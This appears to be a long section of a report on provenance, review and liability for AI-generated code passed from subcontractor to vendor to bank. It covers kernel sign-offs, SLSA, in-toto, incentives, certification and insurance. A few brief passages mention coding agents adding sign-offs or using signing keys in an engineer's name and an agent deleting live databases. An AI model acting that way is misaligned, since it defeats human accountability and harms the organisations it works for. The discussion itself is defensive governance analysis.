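Signatures are often lost when code is handed over. If the vendor copies the subcontractor's function into its own code and commits it again, the new commit has a new identifier and the vendor's signature instead of the subcontractor's. Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, discussed the same problem when somebody proposed a signed line to identify the AI agent behind a change. In the mailing-list thread *[PATCH] Documentation*, one developer objected that most of the hashes would become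 invalid as soon as a maintainer applied the emailed change. To preserve the subcontractor's signatures, a vendor has to deliver the original commit history alongside its own.

### Sign-offs in the Linux kernel

The Linux kernel has the closest public equivalent to a subcontracting chain. A patch (a proposed change, usually sent by email) often goes from its author to the maintainer of one part of the kernel, then to a more senior maintainer, and finally to Linus Torvalds, who runs the project. The author and each maintainer who passes the patch on add a "Signed-off-by" line with their name and email address. According to an older version of the kernel's rules, reproduced in the documentation for the code-review tool Gerrit, these lines help to track patches that pass through "several layers of maintainers".

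A person who signs off on a patch certifies, under the Developer's Certificate of Origin, that they wrote it or otherwise have the right to pass it on as open source. The certificate doesn't cover whether the code works. Reviewers can add a separate "Reviewed-by" line to say they believe the patch is sound, without guaranteeing it. The sign-off and the "Reviewed-by" line are plain text without a cryptographic signature, but outsiders can compare them with the emails in a public archive. The bank would need access to the subcontractor's review system to make the same comparison.

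The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* bars AI agents from adding sign-offs because only humans can legally certify the statement of origin. The person who submits the patch must review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for the contribution. An assistant that fixes bugs must also disclose if it could not build or test the fix.

A similar chain for the payments module would contain the names of an engineer at the subcontractor, one at the vendor and one at the bank. Each engineer would find it harder to assume that somebody else had checked the code. But the subcontractor's engineer would still not have had the missing rule about authorised staff.

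### Why the kernel dropped its AI label

The kernel project used to ask for an "Assisted-by" line naming the agent and model version behind a patch. Jonathan Corbet (2026), who maintains the kernel's documentation, recalled that the line was meant to help developers find the affected commits if a court ruled that a model's output infringed copyright, or if a model proved prone to a particular kind of security flaw. A bank could use such a label to search its systems for other functions from a model known to leave out authorisation checks.

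Developers shortened the label to "LLM" in summer 2026, after complaints that naming models gave AI companies free advertising. The change also removed the information that both original uses of the label needed. In the discussion of Corbet's *[PATCH] coding-assistants* (2026), Konstantin Ryabitsev suggested instead recording how the model was used, for example "LLM [design, codegen, tests]". That label on the bank's release function would have shown that the agent wrote the tests as well as the code.

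Most contributors seem to have ignored the rule. Corbet counted 706 labelled commits in the first test release of Linux 7.2, about 5% of the total. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) puts the share for Linux 7.3 at about 10% of 18,533 commits, although developers believed that actual AI use was much wider. Some contributors had never heard of the rule, and others deliberately left the label off. At least one maintainer removed the labels before applying patches.

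One developer argued in the same discussion that nobody could enforce the rule, because a contributor can deny using AI and there is no definite proof. If maintainers then treat labelled patches with more suspicion, the rule disadvantages only the people who follow it. In July Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior maintainers, objected to removing the label because he already found it useful for many patches. By October he supported its removal, and the current documentation no longer calls for it.

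Maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a patch. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, quotes the Linux news site LWN as reporting that this information should now go in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches. This is enough for kernel reviewers, who receive the email, but a cover letter isn't necessarily part of the code's history. A client in an outsourcing chain could therefore receive all the commits without seeing the cover letter.

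### What other open-source projects require

Hora and Robbes (2026), in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, found written policies on AI contributions in 118 of 1,000 popular GitHub repositories. Of these policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions and 22% discouraged them. Just over half (51%) required disclosure of AI use, and 74% required a human to take part, usually by reviewing and understanding the code.

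A larger study published a few months later, *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026), classified 281 policies. It found that 83.3% permitted or encouraged AI in code contributions, 48.8% required disclosure, and 43.4% expressly made the human contributor accountable. The share of permissive policies was higher than in the earlier study, but the samples differ, so this doesn't prove that projects relaxed their rules. Still, it gives no sign of a general move towards bans.

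Projects don't agree on what contributors should disclose. Of the disclosure requirements that Hora and colleagues recorded, 46% were for a description of how the contributor used AI, 32.8% were for the agent's name and only 13% were for the extent of its use. Some policies also use vague thresholds, such as "significant" or "substantial" help from AI. A subcontractor with several clients could face similarly inconsistent and vague requirements unless the clients agree on a format.

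When policies specified where to put the disclosure, it was the pull request's description in 64.7% of cases and the commit message in 26.7%. A client is less likely to receive the description, because it stays on the code-hosting platform, whereas a commit message stays with the code when a company delivers the full Git history.

A few policies require more than a label. Ghostty, a terminal program, requires contributors to understand all their code and be able to explain it without help from AI. The maintainers of uv, a tool for Python programmers, hold contributors responsible for the code they publish and themselves responsible for whatever they merge and release. Under that rule, a company that accepts a supplier's code becomes responsible for it, and the supplier remains responsible too.

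Some evidence suggests that written policies make a difference. Chen and colleagues, whose study Rahman and colleagues summarise, found that projects with explicit AI policies disclosed AI use more, had richer review discussions and differed in code quality. These are associations, and maintainers who write a policy may already be more careful than others. The kernel's experience also shows that a policy can have little effect.

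All of this evidence comes from open-source projects, where maintainers deal with strangers and their main sanction is to reject the contribution. A client can require disclosure in the contract and withhold payment if the supplier doesn't comply, so compliance could be higher in outsourcing. But the supplier also has more reason to hide its AI use if it expects the client to respond by demanding a lower price.

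### Records for a finished package

A software bill of materials lists the components in a package, with their versions, suppliers and often hashes. The vendor's build tools usually generate it, and the vendor can sign it. The bank can verify the signature, scan the package for components missing from the list, and compare the versions with databases of known vulnerabilities. In March 2026, companies with such a list could have checked within minutes whether they had installed a malicious version of LiteLLM. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to draw up these lists.

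The release function probably would not appear in a bill of materials, because it is new code inside the vendor's own module. A typical bill of materials does not list who wrote or reviewed such code.

In-toto, an open-source framework, records the steps that produce a package. The project's owner first signs a layout, a plan listing the steps and who may carry out each one. Whoever performs a step signs an attestation with the hashes of the files they received and the files they produced. The client checks each signature against the layout, then checks that each step received the same files the previous step produced. If someone at the subcontractor added a line to the release function between review and delivery, the hashes would not match and the check would fail.

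An in-toto attestation can also carry other claims about a file, such as a test result or the outcome of a review. The signature ties the claim to its signer and to an exact version of the file, but the claim can still be false or incomplete. In the invented example, the subcontractor could have signed an accurate attestation that the release function had passed all its tests.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a standard that grades how well a company protects its code. Its records use the in-toto format. It has separate levels for source code and for builds, in which a computer turns source code into a finished package. Version 1.2, announced in November 2025, added the source levels (SLSA, 2025).

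| Level | What the producer must do | What the bank could confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Build 1 | Keep a record of how it built the package | A record exists, but the producer could have forged it |
| Build 2 | Use a hosted build service that signs the record | The package matches the service's signed record |
| Build 3 | Use a service that isolates builds and keeps its signing key away from them | Tampering with the record would be much harder |
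| Source 1 | Keep the code under version control | Which exact version it received |
| Source 2 | Preserve the history, with a tamper-resistant record of each change | Who changed the code and when |
| Source 3 | Enforce the company's own rules automatically | Which rules applied, such as compulsory tests |
| Source 4 | Have two trusted people agree to every change | Two people approved the change |

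At build level 2 and source level 2 and above, the main records come from the build service or code-hosting platform, so they are harder for an individual engineer to fake than a line typed into a commit message.

To verify the payments module, the bank would compute the hash of the delivered package and find the build record for that hash. After checking the build service's signature, it would read which source version went into the build. It would then fetch a summary attestation for that version and compare the source level recorded there with the level in the contract. LiteLLM's customers could have used the first two steps to reject the malicious packages if the company had published signed build records for its genuine releases.

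This procedure is harder when a subcontractor is involved. SLSA's *Source* requirements entitle a customer to these records only for code versions it is authorised to access, and the bank usually has no access to the subcontractor's repository. The bank would need a contractual right to those records, or the vendor would have to check them and pass them on.

### Who counts when agents write and approve code

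SLSA's highest source level requires that changes "MUST be agreed to by two or more trusted persons prior to submission". It defines a trusted person as "a human" whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes. If one AI agent writes the release function and another approves it, the change does not meet this requirement because no trusted person has agreed to it.

| How the change enters the main code | Trusted people who agreed | Enough for level 4? |
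|---|---|---|
| An agent submits it and another agent approves it | 0 | No |
| An engineer submits the agent's code and another agent approves it | 1 | No |
| The agent submits it and the engineer who prompted it approves it | 1 | No |
| An engineer submits the agent's code and a colleague approves it | 2 | Yes |
| The agent submits it and two engineers approve it | 2 | Yes |

Under level 4, the engineer who submits the code counts as one of the two people, even without having read it. This was reasonable when engineers normally wrote the code they submitted. When an agent writes the code, a change can meet level 4 with only one human reader, or with none if the colleague approves it unread. A client that wants two readers should require two approvals from people other than the engineer who prompted the agent.

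SLSA also lets companies allow "trusted robots", which are automated tools, to merge changes without two-party review. Its examples are Dependabot, which updates software components, and bots that move code between repositories. A robot qualifies only if it is limited to explicitly defined contexts and no one person can influence its identity or code. A coding agent arguably fails this test, since a single engineer's prompt determines what it writes. But the definition mentions the robot's code and not its instructions, so a supplier could argue that an agent qualifies. The bank should ask its suppliers for a list of the exceptions they have granted.

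SLSA requires code that has passed review in one repository to be reviewed again before it enters another, which could help an outsourcing client considerably. If the vendor's repository met level 4, two people there would have to approve the subcontractor's release function, and they would have access to the bank's specification. But a bot that imports code can be exempt, so the vendor could skip the second review and still follow the standard. The bank could prevent this by forbidding the exemption for subcontractors' code.

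Under level 4, reviews "should" cover security, which is weaker than "must", and reviewers don't have to compare the code with a client's requirements. The published list of values for the summary attestation stops at level 3, apparently by oversight, so a client may have to ask how its supplier's platform reports two-party review.

### A sample record for the faulty change

The standard records might not have included the rule about authorised staff. A more useful record would describe what the agent had to do and what the reviewer knew. The entries below are invented.

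| Field | Entry for the release function | Would it have exposed the gap? |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Engineer A at the subcontractor; the agent wrote all the code | No |
| Model and version | ExampleModel 4.1 | Only if people already knew that this model tends to omit such checks |
| Instructions | Work order: "Provide a release function for held payments." Prompt: "Write the release function. Users must be logged in." | Yes, to anyone who also had the bank's specification |
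| Tests | 14 tests, all written by the agent and all passed; every test that releases a payment uses a supervisor's account | Yes, to someone who asked what a clerk could do |
| Reviewer | Engineer B at the subcontractor, who had only the work order | Partly, because B could not have checked a rule B had never seen |
| Time spent | 4 minutes | No, though it might prompt a second look |
| Open doubts | None | No |

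The instructions are the most useful field here. The vendor had both the work order and the specification, so one of its engineers could have compared them and noticed the missing rule in a few minutes, without reading any code. This works only if the field contains the actual text of the instructions, because an entry such as "implemented the release function as ordered" would have hidden the problem.

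The field for open doubts could have helped even earlier if Engineer A had written "assumes that any logged-in user may release payments". But someone who has never thought of a question won't list it as a doubt. The subcontractor could instead ask the agent to list its assumptions, which takes almost no effort, but it would then have to search long lists for the one important assumption among many trivial ones.

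The bank could also require a field identifying the line of its specification that each change implements. Engineer A's work order contained no such line, so A would have had to ask the vendor for it or leave the field empty. Either would have drawn attention to the gap before the module reached the bank. SLSA lets companies add their own properties to its summary attestation, so a platform could report whether this field was filled in for every change.

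### What a valid record can hide

A signature shows that someone used a key, but it doesn't show that they understood the code. When developers shortened the kernel's AI label, one reviewer wrote only "LGTM" ("looks good to me") and a "Reviewed-by" line. The patch changed only a few lines of documentation, so it probably needed no more review than that. But the same line could appear under a thousand lines of payment code, and a client that saw only the line could not tell whether the review was adequate.

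A sign-off or signature may not show that a person added it. A coding agent that runs commands on an engineer's computer can often add a sign-off in the engineer's name or use a signing key stored there. A company can make this harder by requiring approval through a separate login that the agent can't use or a hardware key that someone has to touch.

Missing labels are easier to manage in outsourcing than in the kernel, because suppliers pay for their agents and keep accounts. A subcontractor that spends $60,000 a year on model fees and labels almost none of its changes should have to explain why. The vendor could also compare labels with session logs. Neither check would catch an engineer who used a personal account. Companies also need to avoid punishing people who disclose AI use. The maintainers of Deno, a tool for running JavaScript programs, promise contributors that there is "no penalty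 for using AI tools" if they disclose their use, and a client could make the same promise to its suppliers.

Suppliers may refuse to hand over their prompts because a session log can contain another client's code, passwords or working methods that the supplier considers a trade secret. It can also show how little work a person did, which is awkward for a supplier that bills by the hour. As a compromise, the subcontractor can keep the log and give the bank only its hash at delivery. In a dispute, the subcontractor produces the log and the bank checks it against the hash. A match proves that nobody has edited the log since delivery, but not that the log was complete or accurate to begin with. The work order is less sensitive than the prompt, so the vendor should be able to share it, and in this example it would have been enough.

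Records can also become a formality. Engineers who have to fill in seven fields for every change will soon let an agent do it, and the result may look better than an honest entry. TSB's board received a confident summary of its supplier's confirmation letter without the letter itself, and a dashboard showing that every record is complete could mislead a bank similarly. Times and test results are more reliable when the platform records them automatically, but even an accurate time is a poor measure of how carefully someone read the change.

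Sampling can reveal whether reviewers actually checked the code they approved. Shortly after a review, the bank or vendor could pick some changes at random and ask each reviewer to explain what the code does and which requirement they checked. If reviewers had approved one change in five without reading it, a random sample of 20 would include at least one such change about 99% of the time (1 − 0.8²⁰). If the share were one in twenty, the chance would fall to about 64%.

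Random sampling is much worse at finding one particular fault. If the bank re-reads 10% of all changes and its reader catches 60% of the faults in them, it has a 6% chance of finding the missing authorisation check. The bank would do better to re-read every change that moves money or controls access, and sample the rest.

A second review works best when the reviewer doesn't depend on the first one's conclusions. Linux kernel developers are trying this on a large scale with AI. Posch (2026) reports in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* that they have introduced an automated reviewer called Sashiko and obtained a budget to use Meta's models. They run several models on each patch to filter out reports of faults that don't exist. According to Sashiko's published figures, cited in a post on bubbles.town, the tool finds 53.6% of bugs that passed human review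 and later had to be fixed.

That figure covers only bugs that somebody eventually noticed, and it doesn't include false alarms. It comes from an open-source project whose code and discussions are public, so a tool reviewing a bank's private module might do better or worse. Even a good second reviewer could approve the release function if it saw only the work order, and that would add another valid signature to the record.

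## How should checking and liability be divided along the chain?

Records can reveal that a supplier skipped a review, but the supplier still needs a reason to do it. Splitting a loss among all the companies that could have prevented it would give each of them a reason, but the economist Bengt Holmström showed in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) that no way of dividing the loss gives all of them the right incentive.

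### Why sharing the loss is not enough

Holmström's result concerns two or more parties whose efforts produce a joint outcome, such as a profit or a loss. They can see the outcome but not one another's effort, so a contract can only divide the outcome between them. Border (2004) explains the proof in *Moral hazard in teams*. More effort is worthwhile until the last dollar of effort adds only a dollar to the joint outcome. A self-interested party stops earlier, when the last dollar of effort adds only a dollar to its own share. It would stop at the same point only if it received every extra dollar it created, which can't be true of both parties when they divide the same outcome.

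Border writes x for the joint outcome, aᵢ for party i's effort, vᵢ for the cost of that effort and sᵢ(x) for the party's share. Efficient effort requires ∂x/∂aᵢ = vᵢ′, but a self-interested party chooses the effort at which sᵢ′ × ∂x/∂aᵢ = vᵢ′. Both equations hold only if sᵢ′ = 1 for every party. But the shares add up to x, so the sᵢ′ must add up to 1, and they cannot all equal 1 if there is more than one party.

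That argument covers only shares that change smoothly with the outcome. Border's fuller proof also rules out schemes with jumps, such as a bonus for reaching a target. Nobody knows who made too little effort, so everyone's pay has to fall by enough to deter each of them, and those cuts add up to more than the drop in the outcome.

In the bank example, suppose an extra review would cost the subcontractor $30,000 and cut the chance of the $9 million loss by one percentage point. The review would save an average of $90,000 per project. The table divides this saving in the same way as the loss, assuming that every liability cap is 100% of fees and every claim succeeds.

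| Company | Share of the loss | Expected gain from the review |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | $5 million | $50,000 |
| Vendor | $3.4 million | $34,000 |
| Subcontractor | $540,000 | $5,400 |
| Model provider | $60,000 | $600 |
| Total | $9 million | $90,000 |

The review is worth three times its cost, but the subcontractor would spend $30,000 on it to gain $5,400. For the subcontractor to break even, it would have to bear $3 million of the loss, five times its fee, or the review would have to cut the chance of the loss by about 5.6 percentage points instead of one. The calculation leaves out the subcontractor's desire to keep its customer and its reputation. Those motives are weaker if nobody is likely to trace the fault back to it.

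Holmström's own solution was to let the shares add up to less than the whole. The parties could agree that each receives a bonus if the outcome is good enough and nothing otherwise, with an outsider keeping whatever is left. In the example, each of the four companies would have to lose $9 million after the theft for all of them to have the full incentive. The bank would get no compensation, and the other three would each pay $9 million to an outsider. The subcontractor could not pay that much, and after a theft all four companies would want to cancel the agreement. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, also showed that this solution doesn't generally work when the parties dislike risk, as a small company with one large contract surely does.

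### Paying for verified review

Holmström's result depends on effort being unobservable, so a client can also try to make the effort visible and pay for it directly. The bank and the vendor would each gain more than $30,000 from the review. Either could pay the subcontractor to do it and still gain, provided the payer could tell whether the review had happened.

Suppose the vendor pays the subcontractor $30,000 for the review and takes the money back if a spot check finds a change that someone approved without reading. Skipping the whole review would save the subcontractor $30,000, add $5,400 to its expected liability and put the payment at risk. It would be better off skipping the review only if the chance of getting caught was below 82%. Skipping a few changes is harder to detect but also saves less. If the reviewer left one change in twenty unread, the subcontractor would save $1,500 but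 risk the $30,000, because a random sample of 20 changes would include an unread one about 64% of the time. These figures assume that the spot checker can always recognise an unread change, which is optimistic.

This arrangement has practical advantages over raising the subcontractor's cap to $3 million. A company with a $600,000 contract can afford to lose a $30,000 payment but might go bankrupt before paying $3 million. The vendor can settle the payment within weeks, while a theft may happen years later and lead to a long argument about its cause. A theft is also poor evidence of carelessness, because most careless projects never suffer one and some careful projects do. *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (Holmström, 2018) concludes more generally that pay should depend on the most informative measure of performance available.

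In the same lecture, Holmström warns that strong rewards for work that is easy to measure draw effort away from work that is hard to measure. Functions are easy to count and careful reading is hard to measure, so a subcontractor paid by the function has a reason to read less. Paying for each recorded approval could be worse, because subcontractors would probably approve code without reading it carefully if the vendor didn't check the approvals. Holmström cites the bank Wells Fargo, which measured its branch managers' sales performance daily. Some managers opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. The accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million, and it paid $185 million in penalties.

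A field experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat provides good evidence that paying checkers independently and spot-checking their work can change what they report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2012) covers 473 industrial plants over two years. Plants normally chose and paid their own auditors. For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had an independent agency repeat some of their measurements without warning. In the second year, they also tied these auditors' pay to accuracy.

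Under the old system, auditors' reports were 29 percentage points more likely than the repeat measurements to show a plant complying with the limits. The reforms cut these false reports by 23 points, and the plants then reduced their pollution. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more accurately under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from a change of auditors. According to a summary by Duflo and colleagues, auditors under the old system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when 59% did.

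Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a thorough audit of a textile plant would have cost around 40,000, which was some reason to doubt the audits. A client should be similarly suspicious of a supplier that offers careful review for less than the reviewer's wages.

The experiment applies to outsourced code only by analogy. An inspector can repeat a pollution measurement more easily than a client can check how well someone read a function. The researchers also changed several things at once, so the result doesn't show what spot checks would achieve alone. And a well-paid, honest reviewer who has only the work order could still miss the bank's fault.

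### Six ways to divide responsibility

The table compares the main ways of making someone responsible for a fault like the bank's. "The party" means whoever would check the code or pay for the loss under each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Can the party see the code? | Can it pay $9 million? | Main cost | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor answers for everything | Yes, at delivery or earlier | Probably, if it is large | A higher price for the client | The vendor relies on the subcontractor's word |
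| The client reviews last | Only if it receives the source code | Yes, and it bears most of the loss anyway | Its own engineers' time | Everyone else relaxes |
| Liability follows control | Each company sees its own part | The subcontractor can't | Disputes about who controlled what | The company at fault has no money |
| The model provider shares liability | Its systems process the code, but it doesn't know the purpose | Yes | Higher model prices | One flaw leads to claims from many customers at once |
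| An independent assessor certifies | It usually sees a sample of the supplier's controls | Not usually | Audit fees | The supplier picks a lenient assessor |
| An insurer prices the risk | Rarely, so it relies on records | Yes, up to the policy's limit | Premiums | The policy excludes AI, or insured companies take less care |

Holding the vendor responsible for everything is simplest for the bank, which already has a contract with the vendor. National Law Review's *Updating the Boilerplate and Post-Signature Governance* (2026) recommends this approach to companies that buy AI tools, on the grounds that a vendor is best placed to check its own suppliers. The same reasoning applies to outsourced code. Doubling the vendor's liability cap would raise the vendor's share of the loss to $7.4 million and its expected gain from the review to $74,000. But the bank's gain would fall from $50,000 to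 $10,000, so it would have less reason to test the module carefully. A vendor that is liable for its suppliers may also still rely on their word, as SABIS did at TSB.

The bank could do the last review itself, since it knows which staff may release payments and suffers most if the code is wrong. But reading all the code would use up much of what the bank saved by outsourcing, and the other companies might check less carefully. Running a few tests on the most dangerous functions would make better use of the bank's knowledge.

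Making each party liable for what it controls seems fairest, and the Morgan Lewis compromise relies on that principle. *Customer Contracting Toolkit for B2B AI Services*, by Bridge, Costales and colleagues, contains model clauses for companies that buy AI services, published by the Intellectual Property Owners Association, an American trade group. The clauses are written from the customer's side, but they still make the customer responsible for how it uses the AI's outputs, because it controls that use. In high-stakes settings, the customer must also have people review the outputs in proportion to the risk. The provider is liable if it breaks its own promises, such as a warranty or an agreed level of service.

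In the bank's chain, the subcontractor is the customer of the AI service, so a rule based on control would put much of the liability on the company least able to pay. Control is a better basis for deciding who should check for a fault than who should pay for it. The companies can agree on who will check what before the work starts, when none of them is yet trying to avoid paying for a loss.

The strongest argument for making the model provider share liability is that one improvement to its model can benefit thousands of customers. Suppose the provider had to pay 5% of the bank's loss, or $450,000, and the chance of such a loss was 2% a year. The expected cost would be $9,000 a year, or 15% of the subcontractor's $60,000 in model fees, which the provider could add to its prices. But a flaw in the model could affect many customers in the same month, which would make the claims much harder to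 pay. The provider also could not have known about the rule that the vendor left out of the work order, so a better model might have produced the same function.

### Certification of coding agents

An assessor can check a supplier once for many clients, which saves each client the cost of an audit. In July 2026 the app-building platform Lovable (2026) announced that it was the first coding-agent platform to earn the AIUC-1 certificate. The standard's 51 requirements cover areas such as password handling, secure defaults for generated code and human oversight. Every quarter, outside testers also try to make the agent misbehave.

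The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, created the standard and also arranges insurance for certified agents. According to *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* (Stan, 2026), customers of a certified agent are covered through Lloyd's, the London insurance market, against the failures the standard is meant to prevent. One founder argued that independent bodies should test AI agents, just as they, rather than Toyota, crash-test cars (Fortune, 2025). Insurers helped create car crash tests and safety testing for electrical appliances.

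Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, criticizes this combination in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, pointing out that AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. The company seeking a certificate chooses the auditor and decides which agent the audit covers. Zeltser compares this to credit rating agencies, which inflated their ratings before the 2008 financial crisis partly because the companies they rated were paying them. AIUC's founders reply that they have a reason to be strict because they would lose money if a certified agent caused losses. That is reasonable, but the strength of this incentive depends on how much of the loss AIUC would bear and how soon claims would arrive.

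More established organisations are getting involved. In October 2026 AIUC partnered with the AICPA, the American accountants' body that governs SOC 2 audits, to offer a certification of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). The AICPA's involvement could bring more outside scrutiny, although SOC 2 has its own problems. The allegations against Delve, the compliance firm that LiteLLM used, included claims that auditors rubber-stamped reports. Delve denies the allegations. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) records its response that it doesn't issue the reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, and that the supposedly fabricated evidence consisted of standard templates.

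The Gujarat experiment suggests a better design, in which someone other than the supplier chooses and pays the assessor, and a second assessor repeats some of the work. A group of banks could fund this for the vendors they share. Even then, certifying a coding agent would give little assurance about a particular delivery, because a certified agent could have written the bank's release function from the same incomplete prompt.

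### Insurance in 2026

An insurer that covered the entire $9 million would gain the full $90,000 from the review, so it would have the incentive that each company in the chain lacks. But the insured companies would then have less reason to be careful, so the insurer would have to either require the review as a condition of cover or leave each company with part of the loss.

Charpentier (2026), in *Vibe Coding and the Next Silent Cyber Risk*, suggests questions an insurer should ask, such as whether qualified people other than the one who prompted the agent review high-risk functions, and whether the company can reconstruct how a change went from prompt to live system. Charpentier would set stricter conditions for code that handles payments or permissions than for an internal prototype. An insurer would need good records to work out the cause of a loss, but wouldn't have to read the code.

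Many American insurers are moving away from covering this risk. Older business policies often covered losses from AI because they didn't mention it, which lawyers call "silent AI". *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) reported in December that insurers were ending this coverage. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for much of the American market, introduced optional exclusions for general liability policies in January 2026. The broadest, form CG 40 47, removes cover for injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI, which it defines to include models that write code. Insurers worry that one faulty AI system could cause thousands of identical claims, and they have few past losses on which to base prices.

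*The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports 4,078 state filing records for these exclusions by the end of July 2026, up from none in mid-2025, with 2,369 already in force. The count comes from an insurance marketplace that sells to building contractors, and it covers filings, not policies or refused claims. Rosanes warns that a contractor who used AI for a single estimate could lose cover for a later claim on the whole job.

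The best-documented exclusions would make little difference to the bank's loss because they apply to general liability insurance, which mainly covers injury, property damage and certain advertising claims. The stolen $9 million is a purely financial loss, so the vendor and the subcontractor would look to errors-and-omissions insurance, which covers mistakes in professional work. Rosanes' count includes these policies but doesn't give a separate figure for them. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported in November that AI exclusions were spreading through errors-and-omissions policies too and that most policyholders hadn't checked. If the subcontractor's policy used the same broad wording, one function written by an agent might be enough for the insurer to refuse the claim.

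New products cover some of the gap. The voice-AI company ElevenLabs was the first to get its agents insured on the basis of an AIUC-1 certificate, according to InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, raised $10 million to monitor companies' AI agents, block harmful actions and back the remaining risk with its own money, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers are adding explicit AI cover while American ones concentrate on exclusions.

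These products mostly seem designed to cover what an agent does while running. *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that deleted live databases at the software company PocketOS in April 2026. The bank's case is different because the agent had finished long before the theft, and by then the faulty code was ordinary software. A bank that requires its suppliers to have insurance should therefore read the policies, since proof of insurance may not reveal an AI exclusion.

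### A proposal

The proposal below combines the strongest parts of these arrangements. Nobody has tested the combination in an outsourcing chain, and most of the evidence for it comes from open-source projects, laboratory experiments and other industries.

The proposal assigns checking and liability separately, though contracts often use one rule for both. Whoever is best placed to notice a fault checks for it, and a company that can afford the loss carries most of the liability. The vendor is liable to the bank for everything it delivers, with a higher cap for unauthorised payments. The subcontractor's liability is limited to what it can pay or insure, and the vendor pays the subcontractor separately for verified review.

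One named person is accountable for each change and decides whether it may go ahead. For a minor change, that person can be an engineer at the subcontractor. For the release function, it should be an engineer at the vendor, who can see both the code and the bank's specification. That engineer doesn't have to do every check, but must confirm that each checker has finished.

Each risk also has one assigned checker, so no company can assume that another is dealing with it. Other people may still check for it.

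| What could go wrong | Checker | What the checker does |
|---|---|---|
| The work order leaves out the rule about authorised staff | Vendor's accountable engineer | Compares the work order with the bank's specification before sending it |
| The code lacks the authorisation check | Subcontractor's reviewer, who did not prompt the agent | Reads the function with the bank's rule at hand |
| The tests cover only supervisors | Vendor's tester | Tries to release a payment as a clerk |
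| The delivered package differs from the reviewed code | Vendor's release engineer | Matches the package to the reviewed version |
| The module doesn't fit the bank's actual staff roles | Bank's acceptance tester | Repeats the clerk test on the bank's own system |
| A thief uses a stolen password | Bank's security team | Investigates alerts about unusual releases |
| The subcontractor can't pay its share of a loss | Vendor's contract manager | Reads its insurance policy, including any AI exclusion |

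The depth of review depends on how much harm a fault could do. Cutting the chance of a loss by one percentage point is worth 1% of that loss, so a review that achieves this should cost no more than roughly that amount. The losses below are invented, except for the last, which is the bank's loss in the example.

| Possible loss | Example | Value of a one-point cut in risk | Minimum review |
|---|---|---|---|
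| $5,000 | Wording on a screen | $50 | Automated tests and an AI reviewer |
| $200,000 | Figures in an internal report | $2,000 | The same, plus an engineer who did not prompt the agent |
| $9 million | Release of held payments | $90,000 | The same, plus the vendor's accountable engineer, the clerk test and a reader from the bank |

The bank should set the level when it writes the specification, because a work order for "a release function" may not show that the function is dangerous. Any change that affects payments, logins or permissions should automatically get the highest level.

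The bank reads all the highest-level changes and a random sample of the others. It picks the sample after the subcontractor has approved the changes, so nobody can prepare for it. If the bank has no suitable engineers, it can hire an assessor, but it should choose and pay that assessor itself. The results determine whether the subcontractor keeps its payment for review.

Finally, anyone who doubts a change has to write the doubt down, and each company passes it on in the original words so that it isn't lost in a summary, as one was at TSB. At the highest level, the company that receives a doubt must answer it before accepting the code. If the subcontractor asks who may release payments and the vendor replies "any logged-in user", the vendor becomes responsible for that answer. This gives the subcontractor a reason to ask. It could also lead suppliers to send hundreds of trivial doubts to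 protect themselves, so at the lower levels suppliers should only have to record their doubts.

Suppose the bank's tests and sampling cost $15,000 on top of the $30,000 review. The total of $45,000 would be about 1% of the vendor's fee. If all these checks together still cut the risk by only one percentage point, they would cost half of the expected saving. If they cut it by less than half a point, they would cost more than they saved.

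### Can human review keep pace with agents?

People can't carefully read everything that agents write, and the proposal doesn't require them to. At an assumed $100 an hour, $30,000 buys 300 hours of review, which is 18 minutes for each of 1,000 changes. If 50 of those changes affect payments or permissions and the reviewers spend all their time on those, they have six hours for each.

The argument gets weaker as the amount of dangerous code grows. If agents produced 500 such changes, the same budget would allow 36 minutes for each. The bank would then have to pay for more review, accept changes more slowly, or design the module so that fewer functions can move money. The last option is probably the cheapest, and could be done with a shared permissions component, for example.

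### Can small subcontractors carry the risk?

A small subcontractor that could never pay $3 million might still sign a contract that caps its liability at that amount, while more cautious companies would decline the work. The vendor could be left with the subcontractors that worry least about losses.

The proposal avoids this by leaving most of the liability with the vendor, who will charge the bank for carrying it. The subcontractor's incentive to review then depends heavily on sampling. If the bank or vendor stops sampling to save money, the subcontractor can keep its review payment while reviewing almost nothing. The accountable engineer should therefore also have to confirm that the sampling took place.

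### Will the named person become a scapegoat?

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines well-known accidents involving automated systems and the media coverage that followed. The term describes a person who absorbs the blame when a complex system fails, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. This person is typically the nearest human operator, according to an account of Elish's work by EPIC, a professional network for ethnographers. By taking the blame, the operator protects the technology's reputation.

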